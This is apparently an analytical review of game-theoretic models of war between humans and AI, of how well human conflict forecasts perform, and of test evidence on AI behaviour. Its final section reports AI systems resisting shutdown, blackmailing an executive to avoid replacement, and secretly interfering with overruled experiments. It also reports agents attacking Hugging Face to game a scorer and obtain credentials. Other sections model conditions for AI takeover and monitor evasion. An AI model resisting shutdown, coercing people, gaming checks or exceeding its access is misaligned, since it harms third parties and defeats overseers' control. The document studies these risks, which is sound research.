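| Type of game | Is attacking alone better than peace? | If attacked, is fighting back better than holding back? | Number of rankings |
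|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | 3 |
| Chicken | Yes | No | 3 |
| Peace is dominant | No | No | 5 |

"Peace is dominant" means that each side does best by holding back, whatever the other does. Several of the 12 rankings are implausible. In three of them, for example, a side's best outcome is to be attacked while it holds back.

If being attacked while peaceful is instead the worst outcome, only three rankings remain. One is a prisoner's dilemma and the other two are stag hunts. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if a successful surprise attack is better than lasting peace, and a stag hunt otherwise.

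Humans and AI might also rank the outcomes differently. If each side can have any of the three remaining rankings, there are nine combinations, and peace is an equilibrium in only four of them. In the other five, at least one side would gain from a surprise attack.

Any probability has to come from evidence about the payoffs, not from these counts. Two of the three rankings are stag hunts, but that does not make a stag hunt twice as likely as a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's game, peace is worth 3,000 to each side. If a successful surprise attack is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 5,000, the chance of a prisoner's dilemma is 40%. If the range extends to 10,000, the chance is 70%, even though the possible rankings are the same.

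### What each model assumes

The next table compares six of the models. The Salib and Goldstein column describes their game under present law, and the Thompson column describes the case of a single dominant AI.

| | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Salib and Goldstein | Saklakov | Goldstein | Mohseni | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main result** | An uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone | Both sides attack | A patient AI takes over | War is a serious risk | Without leverage, humans need an aligned AI to stay as well off as before | A patient AI taxes people |
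| **Players** | One human, one robot | Two | One AI, one human authority | Two | Two in most results | One AI; humans have no choices |
| **Chance that an attack succeeds** | Robot can always bypass the human | Included in the payoffs | 100% | Any | Not modelled; failed bargaining has costs | 100% |
| **Time horizon** | One decision | One round | Endless | One or two rounds | One agreement; two periods in one result | Endless |
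| **Shutdown risk** | Human decides | A form of attack | Fixed per step | Something to bargain over | Humans can halt AI progress in one result | None |
| **Information** | Robot is unsure what the human wants | Payoffs are known | Incentives are known | Sides may disagree about the odds | AI can hide its capability in one result | Payoffs are known |
| **Gains from trade** | None | None without contract rights | None | Make peace more valuable | Disappear as AI stops needing humans | AI prefers taxing to trading |
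| **AI's goals** | Same as the human's | Conflict with humans' | Its own reward | Conflict with humans' | Its own goal, plus some care for humans | No care for humans |
| **What would reverse the result** | Frequent human errors | Peace worth more than a surprise attack, plus trust | A negligible risk of shutdown | Agreement about the odds and promises that both sides trust | Humans able to impose large costs on the AI | An impatient AI, or one that can profitably replace people |

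For Salib and Goldstein, Saklakov and Thompson, the change in the last row works by altering the value of attacking relative to peace. In Goldstein's model, such a change would help but might not prevent war, because disagreement about the odds or a lack of trust could still cause it.

### Can humanity and AI each be one player?

Salib and Goldstein give two reasons for treating AI as one player. Copies of a system with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate, and the first human-level AI may discourage investment in rivals. The first reason depends on what the goals are, because if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies may compete for the same chips. The second is hard to reconcile with the article's description of several companies racing to build such systems.

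Goldstein argues that the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game, so the same analysis can apply to one superintelligence, a swarm of copies or a government of different AI systems. This is reasonable if the group can make decisions together and stick to them. If it can't, the number of players is part of the game's structure. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly argues that comparing one attacker with one defender is not enough when many actors share power.

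Saklakov conjectures that one AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a world with several AIs. Suppose each AI independently has a 5% chance of preferring attack to peace, and any attacker can start a general war. The chance of war is then 5% with one AI, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Fifty identical copies would not be independent, so the chance might stay at 5%, but if they did attack, all fifty would attack together.

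This calculation assumes that a lone attacker is dangerous. If the attacker has a tenth of all resources and everyone else unites against it, the ratio form of the contest model gives it a 10% chance of winning when *k* is 1 and about a 1% chance when *k* is 2. An AI that expected this response would have less reason to attack. Having more players therefore makes war more likely if attacks spread, but can make it less likely if the others reliably unite against an attacker.

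### If AI systems compete with each other

Competition between AI systems could hurt people or protect them. Saklakov suggests that one misaligned AI might act against humans first to gain an advantage over another. Thompson considers rival superintelligences that each control an area but cannot overpower one another. If people can move to a rival that takes less, a patient AI steals less so that they stay. But this protection disappears if people can't move or the AI systems collude.

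*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a milder form of competition, in which AI providers with different goals advise the same user. If some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's, then under some further conditions the user does as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. For example, if one provider cares only about price and another only about quality, an equal average of their goals matches those of a shopper who cares equally about both. But no average would match if every provider also wanted the shopper to depend more on AI. The result applies to the advice AI systems give, not to whether they would use force.

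Mohseni finds that AI systems that don't care about people will compete for human help only up to what that help is worth to them. If an AI can produce 90% as much without people as with them, competition can raise the human share of resources to at most 10%.

Competition can also favour AI systems that leave less to humans. In another of Mohseni's results, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share to humans, so it grows more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves them nothing. Monitors can offset this advantage by detecting misaligned variants and taking some of their resources.

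Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of resources to humans, and monitors detect half of the misaligned variants and take 60% of the resources of each one they detect. The expected penalty is 30%, which is more than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so a few misaligned variants would die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Once misaligned variants make up more than a third of the population, they take over. If monitors detected only 30% of them to begin with, the expected penalty would be 18%, and even a few could spread. A model with one AI player cannot represent this change in the population, because the AI's goals are fixed.

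### If some AI systems side with humans

Even a minority of AI systems loyal to humans could change the odds of winning a war. Suppose AI systems have twice as many resources as humans, and *k* is 2. If they all fight humans, they have an 80% chance of winning. If a quarter of them, by resources, side with humans, the rest have a 50% chance of winning, and if half do, the rest have a 20% chance.

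Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a strong national identity within human states, so that they are less likely to identify with a separate AI government. He also proposes making AI systems very different from one another, drawing on Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him, but may fail if its members cannot act together.

Uncertainty about AI systems' loyalty could also make peace harder. Suppose the hostile AI systems expect every other system to join them and put their chance of winning at 80%, while humans expect a quarter to defect and put the AI systems' chance at 50%. If each side would lose a tenth of the total resources by fighting, the AI systems will demand at least 70% and humans will offer at most 60%, so the two sides can't reach a deal.

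Loyal systems might also do less for people than they would like to. Mohseni points out that when several AI systems care about humans, each benefits from what the others give people, so each has a reason to leave the giving to the others. If resources also go to systems that keep more for themselves, one well-aligned AI is not enough to protect people.

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) provides the only evidence here from people and AI systems playing against each other, in a game of conquest with several players. People won 41.5% of the time, significantly more often than the standard language-model agents. They negotiated with more opponents, made simpler deals and were far less likely to promise support, but both groups followed through on agreements at similar rates. Skill at choosing partners may therefore matter in such conflicts, and two-player models leave it out. But the game requires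 players to compete, so their choices are weak evidence about whether humans and AI would start a war.

### If people are divided

Dividing humanity into several players can change the shutdown risk an AI faces. If ten governments can each shut down an AI alone, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so per step, the total risk is about 1% per step. In the first table, this would make a patient AI switch from cooperating to taking over, even though no government had become more hostile. If a shutdown required all ten to agree, the risk would be close to zero and the AI would cooperate, but the switch would be much harder to use in an emergency. Saklakov suggests that jointly monitored off switches could help keep the risk low.

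Divided humans may also lose their bargaining power. Suppose an AI needs chips that are worth 40 to it and cost 10 to supply. A single supplier could charge up to 40, but two rival suppliers would undercut each other until the price fell to about 10. Mohseni concludes that a human group benefits from an AI's dependence on it only if the AI cannot get the same thing elsewhere. In one calculated example, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much sooner.

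Leaders may also gain from a conflict that hurts their people. Goldstein warns that politicians could blame AI systems for job losses and start a war to distract from problems at home. A model that represents humanity as one player would leave out this motive if peace were better for humanity as a whole.

States could also fight each other using AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each align an AI with their own interests, the two AIs will also be in conflict. Making the systems more obedient would not prevent such a war. Saklakov adds that a group afraid of another's AI might rush to build or capture an AI, or offer one rewards for its loyalty. An AI with no reason to fight humanity as a whole could then gain from helping one side against the other.

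Smaller wars could also create these problems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that leaders in such wars will increasingly expect AI to give them a decisive advantage. It also predicts that as more parties adopt different AI systems, there will be more failures that arise only from interactions between systems and are hard for human overseers to detect. For example, two defensive systems could each treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and escalate, even if neither system was misaligned and neither government wanted to fight.

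## How well have models of human conflict matched real conflicts?

Models of human conflict have a mixed record. Forecasting systems usually predict correctly that a current war will continue, but they often miss new ones. Bargaining theory can explain many wars after they happen, which is easier than predicting them. Trade and peace tend to go together, though this may be partly because peace encourages trade. Models of human-AI conflict borrow the same methods, so this record is the nearest available test of them.

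### Four ways to check a conflict model

The easiest test of a conflict model is whether its mechanism could plausibly cause a conflict. Epstein's model of rebellion passes because a few rules about grievance and fear of arrest produce recognisable outbursts of unrest. Kustov (2017) simulates ethnic violence in artificial societies, drawing on the theory that violence is more likely when differences in income and power coincide with ethnic identity. Neither simulation shows that its mechanism caused any real war.

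Researchers can also measure a model's inputs, compare its output with past events, or use it to predict future events. None of these checks is conclusive, as the table shows.

| Kind of validation | What researchers check | How a wrong model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | Whether the rules could produce the conflict | Other rules could produce it too |
| Measured inputs | Whether the starting numbers are realistic | The rules that use the numbers could be wrong |
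| Reproduced pattern | Whether the output resembles past events | The modeller could have adjusted the inputs until it did |
| Prediction of new cases | Whether the output matches later events | A few correct predictions could be luck |

Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues (2014), in *Group segregation and urban violence*, studied whether rival groups in a divided city should live apart or closer together. They built an agent-based model of Jerusalem from detailed data on where people lived, and chose the parameter values that best reproduced where violence had occurred. They then used the model to estimate how different levels of segregation would affect violence in several possible futures for the city.

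The model matches past violence partly because the researchers chose its parameters to produce that match. Two models can also match the past equally well but make different predictions. Suppose a mixed district has ten violent incidents a year and a segregated one has two. One model attributes the difference to contact between the groups, and another attributes it to a dispute over a holy site in the mixed district. Both can reproduce the number of incidents in each district. If the groups in the mixed district moved apart, the first model would predict a fall to two incidents a year, and the second would predict no change.

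Evidence from other cities does not settle which kind of model is right. During the 2002 violence in Ahmedabad, India, mixed neighbourhoods suffered more than segregated ones, but some researchers blamed segregation for the 2001 riots in Bradford, Oldham and Burnley in England. A model that fits one city may therefore be a poor basis for decisions in another.

### How far forecasts beat simple baselines

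Predicting events before they happen is a harder test, because nobody can adjust a model to fit an outcome they do not know. The best-documented attempts involve the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS and have organised two competitions for other researchers.

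*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the first competition, in which 15 teams predicted changes in state-based violence, meaning conflicts where at least one side is a government. The forecasts covered Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most of the teams' models did worse on common measures of error than the simplest benchmark, a "no-change" forecast, which always predicts that the number of deaths will stay the same.

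The organisers were more positive in their earlier account for PRIO. They reported that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that a combination of all the forecasts was significantly better than the average individual forecast. The accounts could all be true if only a few models beat the baseline, or if the ranking depended on the measure of error. A combined forecast can also beat the average individual forecast without beating a forecast of "no change".

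For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. This time they had to predict the number of deaths, and could give a range of possible numbers with their probabilities. As of February 2025, PRIO ranked its own benchmark, a simple forecast based on past deaths called Conflictology, first for both countries and smaller areas. The closest competitor for countries was the model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which treats each country as moving between conditions such as peace and war.

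One of the competing teams, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), reports better results from its own evaluation in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. The team divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 grid squares and forecast deaths in each one up to a year ahead. Its models beat benchmarks based on past conflict in almost every comparison, but by very small margins. The margins were small partly because fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths in an average month, so every reasonable forecast was nearly always right.

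The researchers scored simulated forecasts of known quality to test what such small margins meant, and concluded that the margins probably reflected sizeable improvements. Their models' advantage was also clear in countries that had some violence. But Conflictology was still ahead of them in PRIO's February 2025 ranking. Elaborate forecasting methods therefore seem to add something to knowing where people have recently been fighting, but not enough to outperform simpler methods reliably.

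### Why new wars are harder to predict

Conflicts tend to continue and to recur in the same places. According to *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the best current predictors all come from conflict history, such as the number of recent deaths and the time since the last conflict. A model that uses only conflict history cannot predict violence in a place that has been peaceful. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own model, which covers only areas with deaths in the previous 12 months.

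Other information helps less with timing. A country's economy and institutions may show that it is at risk, but they usually change too slowly to show when fighting will begin. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out there.

New wars are also rare, so even an accurate warning system would give mostly false alarms. Suppose war breaks out each month in one of every 1,000 peaceful places, and a system warns of 80% of these wars but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other places. About 98% of its warnings would be wrong.

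Common ways of scoring forecasts make the problem worse. In an example from Hegre and colleagues, a country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none, an average of 1.2. Suppose the score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Forecasting 1.2 deaths instead of none improves the expected score by only 1%. Forecasting 60, to draw attention to the danger, makes the score 25 times worse than forecasting none. Training a model on such a score therefore pushes it toward predicting peace. *The geometry of conflict* suggests adding a large, separate reward for correctly predicting new conflicts. The second VIEWS competition dealt with part of the problem by letting forecasters state small probabilities like this 1% directly.

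If a government prevented a war because of a forecast, that forecast would count as a false alarm. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but that the team rarely learns how.

### Do power shifts and uncertainty lead to war?

Supporters of bargaining theory usually illustrate it with history. Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as wars that a shift in power arguably caused. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate disagreement about what the other side will do by quoting the historian Geoffrey Blainey on rulers who seized territory without expecting a serious war, as Louis XIV did in 1701 and Frederick the Great did in 1740. Hard fighting followed both times.

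These examples show that the theory can describe real wars, but they were chosen because wars had occurred. A proper test must also include rivalries that stayed peaceful. Suppose power was shifting before eight of ten wars. That would support the theory if power was shifting in only 20% of the peaceful rivalries, but not if it was shifting in 80% of them.

Testing these models requires information that is hard to get. Researchers would need to know how large a shift in power leaders expected and how damaging a war would have been. To test whether private information causes wars, they would have to find out what each side was hiding. Historians still disagree even about German leaders' motives in 1914.

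The theory is also hard to refute. In their survey, Baliga and Sjöström list the simplifying assumptions of the basic model, which include two united sides, a prize that can be divided in any way, no misperceptions and a war that settles everything. Other models relax each of these. If two states fight when the basic model predicts peace, a supporter can say that one of its assumptions did not hold. The supporter may be right, but because this reply is available, a single war can rarely show that the theory is wrong.

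Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls who receives which information. Nanes (2019) surveyed 800 residents of Baghdad for *Police integration and support for anti-government violence in divided societies*. The theory was that after power shifts towards one group, the weaker group may rebel because it cannot trust the state's promises, and that including members of the weaker group in the police would make those promises more believable.

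Sunnis, the minority, supported anti-government violence less when they were told that the police were integrated. This information also made them less afraid of future repression, but it had no such effect on Shias. This is good evidence for a commitment problem, because the theory predicts an effect on the group that has to rely on the state's promises. But the experiment measured survey answers, not behavior. Many people who support violence never take part in it, and a rebellion also depends on leaders, weapons and the government's response.

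### Does trade prevent violence?

Salib and Goldstein support their case for AI contract rights with several studies of trade and peace. The studies measured different things, as the next table shows. The table's descriptions of the findings come from Salib and Goldstein.

| Study | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Barbieri and Schneider (1999) | A review of earlier studies | About twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite |
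| Oneal and Russett (1999) | Relations between countries from 1885 to 1992 | Countries that depend on each other economically fight less |
| Jha (2013) | Indian cities | Cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today |
| Jha and Shayo (2019) | A randomised trial with Israeli voters | People given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace |

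The two-to-one count is weaker support than it may seem. About a third of the studies that found a link found that trade was associated with more conflict. Counting gives careful and careless studies equal weight, and several studies of the same countries and years are not independent of one another. The review is also more than 25 years old.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead because companies may avoid trading with a likely enemy. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of countries, each with a 2% chance of war, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 20% chance. Trade has no effect on these chances, but 80 of the friendly pairs trade and only 20 of the hostile ones do. On average, war breaks out in 5.6% of the pairs that trade and 16.4% of those that don't. A researcher who ignored the earlier hostility would conclude that trade cuts the risk of war by about two-thirds.

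Statistical methods can adjust for such differences only if researchers can measure them. Oneal and Russett studied the effects of democracy and international organisations along with trade, and the three often occur together, so it can be hard to tell how much of the peace is due to trade. Trade also did not prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914, although each was among the other's main trading partners.

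Past hostility between today's groups is less likely to explain Jha's result, because the trade came long before the peace it is meant to explain. But the cities that attracted trade may have differed in other lasting ways, such as wealth or location. Jha also studied neighbours under one government, which can punish rioters, whereas no court could punish the winner in Salib and Goldstein's game.

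The trial by Jha and Shayo gives the best causal evidence because it assigned shares at random. It is also the closest to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because it gave people property that peace might make more valuable. However, it measured votes, and a voter gives up almost nothing by voting for peace. An AI would give up far more by choosing peace over a promising attack.

Salib and Goldstein's numbers depend on the claim that enough future trade can outweigh a permanent victory, and none of the four studies tests this claim. In most human wars, the loser survives and can trade again, so the winner does not have to give up all future trade. The studies make it more plausible that AI contract rights would reduce the risk of conflict, but they do not show by how much.

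### What carries over to a conflict with AI

The logic of these models applies to any two sides with goals, human or not. A company's AI has the same reasons as a kingdom to prefer a settlement to a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that their proposal requires only that an AI respond rationally to incentives, which people can check by observing its behaviour.

However, the logic supports its conclusions only if the assumptions are true. Evidence from human wars helps show that they are true of humans, but humans have a great deal in common with their enemies and might have very little in common with an AI.

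| What human enemies share | Why it matters | How an AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Both sides lose lives, so both find war costly | It could restore lost copies from storage |
| Territory | Both sides can divide land and see who crosses a border | It could run on computers in many countries |
| Lifespans | Leaders on both sides plan over similar periods | It could last for centuries, or its owner could replace it within months |
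| A history of wars | Each side can estimate its chances from earlier fights | Neither side would have fought such a war before |

Some of these differences change a model's inputs but don't make it useless. For example, an AI that could restore its copies would suffer smaller losses in a war, and the bargaining model can take losses of any size. Modellers would need to measure those losses in AI systems, because casualty figures from human wars would not help.

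Other findings may depend on human psychology. The Sunnis in Nanes's experiment felt safer when they knew the police included members of their own group. An AI might not feel any safer if other AI systems helped to oversee it, unless it expected them to share its goals. Israeli voters may have changed their minds because owning shares led them to follow the news or think differently about Palestinians. An AI that already had all the relevant information might not change its behaviour.

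There is some evidence that data from one human conflict can help predict another. Mittermaier and colleagues compared a model trained on all of Africa and the Middle East with a set of models that each covered one region. The regional models did slightly worse, so adding data from wars in other regions did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it. But all of these wars were between people, and the most useful pattern in such data is that violence tends to continue where it has already occurred. A first war between humans and AI would have no earlier violence to learn from, and these models are worst at predicting such cases.

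## What does the recorded behaviour of AI systems say about the models' inputs?

AI systems have resisted shutdown, blackmailed people in simulations and attacked a real company, apparently mostly because doing so helped them finish a task. This behaviour supports the models' assumption that an AI can have reasons to act against people, but gives much less support to the assumption that an AI wants to survive or gain power for as long as it can. There is some evidence about whether AI systems act together, but very little about how patient they are or whether they would keep a deal with people.

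| Input | Why the models need it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goals | Payoffs stay fixed during a game | How much behaviour changes with wording and between runs |
| Value of continued operation | Determines what an AI loses if people shut it down | Tests with a threat of shutdown or replacement |
| Weight on future payoffs | Sets the discount factor | Agents' choices about giving up the rest of a run |
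| Acting together | Determines whether AI systems count as one player | The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Response to offers and threats | Determines whether a settlement is possible | Replacement tests, and requests between agents |

### Resistance to shutdown

In the best-known test, Palisade Research asked 13 leading models to solve maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

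Clearer instructions greatly reduced the models' resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that the test involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about what an AI would do in a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately.

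| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instructions give shutdown priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Even 1,000 compliant runs are consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

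One reader objected that the AI models may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. In that case, developers would have to anticipate and forbid every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that a narrow motive to finish the current task was enough to explain why the models resisted shutdown. Both explanations fit the data, but they have different implications for the conflict models.

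### How long would the motive last?

In Saklakov's model, an AI earns a reward at every step while it runs. But an AI with the narrow motive gains nothing from running after it finishes its task. Suppose it earns 1 per step for ten steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step. Cooperating is then worth 9.15, while a takeover that carries no penalty and is certain to succeed is worth 8.56, so the AI cooperates. With endless rewards, the values are about 50 and 99, so the AI takes over.

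In this version, a takeover that sacrifices no reward benefits the AI only if the task lasts at least 16 steps. If the AI has to give up ten steps' reward to take over, the task has to last at least 64. So the length of the tasks that developers give AI systems could matter as much as whether the systems have a survival drive.

If shutdown is certain after the current step, however, even the AI with a ten-step task does better by resisting. Palisade's test put models in this position by announcing, in the middle of a task, that shutdown was certain. The results are therefore little evidence of how an AI would react to a 1% risk of shutdown.

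### Threats of replacement

*Agentic misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The study ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

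These rates reflect two motives, because the model faced replacement and the prompt also gave it a goal, promoting American interests, that its replacement would oppose. Anthropic therefore tested each motive separately. Some models misbehaved when they faced replacement by a better system with the same priorities, and some misbehaved when there was a conflict of goals but no plan to replace them. No model misbehaved when neither motive was present.

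The result for replacement alone is stronger evidence that models value continued operation than the shutdown tests are, because a successor could have done the same work. Direct orders not to misbehave also often failed, whereas clear instructions nearly eliminated resistance to shutdown. But blackmail rates ranged from zero to 96%, and a conflict of goals was sometimes enough to prompt misbehaviour without any threat to the model. A commentary in Lawfare therefore goes too far in describing essentially every model as willing to blackmail, spy or even kill to avoid replacement or shutdown.

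In the bargaining models, a threat can persuade the other side to settle. In this test, the threat of replacement provoked an attack, but the AI had nothing to gain by accepting. A test closer to the bargaining models would offer it something in return, such as a promise to store a copy of it.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The main objection to these tests is that the researchers left the models almost no alternative. In the blackmail scenario, other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. Anthropic acknowledges that models preferred ethical options when they had them. The 96% is therefore the rate at which a model chose blackmail over failure, and modellers can't infer from it how often an AI at a real company would blackmail anyone.

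The researchers answer that they restricted the options deliberately, so that any misbehaviour would take one form that they could measure and compare between models. They think the exact scenarios are unlikely, but that similar situations will become more likely as companies give AI systems more work and authority. This is a good defence of the tests as warnings, but it does not make the rates more realistic.

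Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply immediately with a shutdown, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of cases. This share rose to 89% when the instructions had told it in advance to comply. Some of its resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. In the blackmail scenario, Claude misbehaved more when its output described the situation as real, so tests could also underestimate the problem.

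At least one case of coercion has since occurred outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that the basic situation is not purely fictional.

### Do newer models have stable goals?

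Later Claude models do much better on the blackmail test, but this may not mean their goals have changed. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. A low blackmail rate on a test that resembles a model's training is therefore poor evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

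Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment but its human colleagues decide to go ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered in 13 runs but told the team each time.

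With only 20 runs, the true rate of secret interference for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be from about 34% to 74%. A model that never interfered secretly in its runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank models.

In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who was hiding from investors a payment to himself. In one run, it sent the investors a misleading figure and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud and then disobeyed the founder by warning the investors.

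What GPT-5.5 discovered in each run may explain some of these differences. But a modeller who gave it fixed payoffs for obedience and honesty would probably predict at least one of the runs wrongly. Treating the AI's payoffs as uncertain would be more realistic, as in the bargaining example where humans do not know whether they face a weak AI or a strong one.

### What the Hugging Face attack suggests about motives

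In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They had other AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and each agent could be assigned more than one motive.

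| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the scorer, the program that graded their work | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was available | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they were testing | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive of about 60% of the agents was to understand the scorer, which they hoped to trick into passing them. Survival is not among the motives. However, the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives.

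Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, to get information for the others. One of them reasoned that its "utility" was "maybe already near zero", because it thought the scorer would fail it anyway. A model in which every copy of an AI puts its own survival first would not predict that the agents would agree. But the agents might still have protected the group, and the evidence does not show how they would have reacted if people had tried to shut them all down.

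Two-thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, which is some evidence that AI systems seek power, at least as a means to an end. This supports the idea behind the power-seeking theorems, that greater access is useful for many goals. But these agents mainly wanted access to cheat on a test, and one of the main organisers seemed to lose interest in the attack when it failed to find what it needed. The evidence therefore does not fully support models that assume an endless desire for resources.

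One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. Both could be right, since an AI does not need a survival drive to attack people in the way of its task. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how their training led to this behaviour. METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

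### Can many agents act as one player?

The attack shows that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also duplicated one another's efforts and sometimes came into conflict. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the main participant was a single internal OpenAI model and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one model, and they were all trying to pass the same kind of test. Treating such a group as one player is reasonable, but less so for AI systems with different goals.

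Agents were much more likely to join the attack if they were in contact with the others. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part. But of the 533 that were active in the group's discussions around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. Rebellion spreads similarly in Epstein's model, although people in the model respond to a lower risk of arrest.

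The agents mostly shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades. They did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others, as purely self-interested players might. One agent asked the group for permission to contact an outsider and obeyed when another refused on ethical grounds. But these dealings were among AI agents, so they do not show how an AI would respond to an offer from people. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, and the agent did not try to do so in any of them.

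The evidence on patience is even weaker. Agents looking for volunteers often approached those with little time left, which resembles the last-round problem in repeated trade. Some agents clearly weighed consequences. One cancelled a risky experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own task.

Researchers still cannot infer a discount factor from these choices, because an agent that expects no payoff from the rest of its run loses nothing by giving it up, however patient it is. To measure patience, they would need to see agents choose between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later.

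### What a rate of 10 in 122 means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. That is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The next table gives the results for each model, using AISI's run counts.

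| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 3% | 1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
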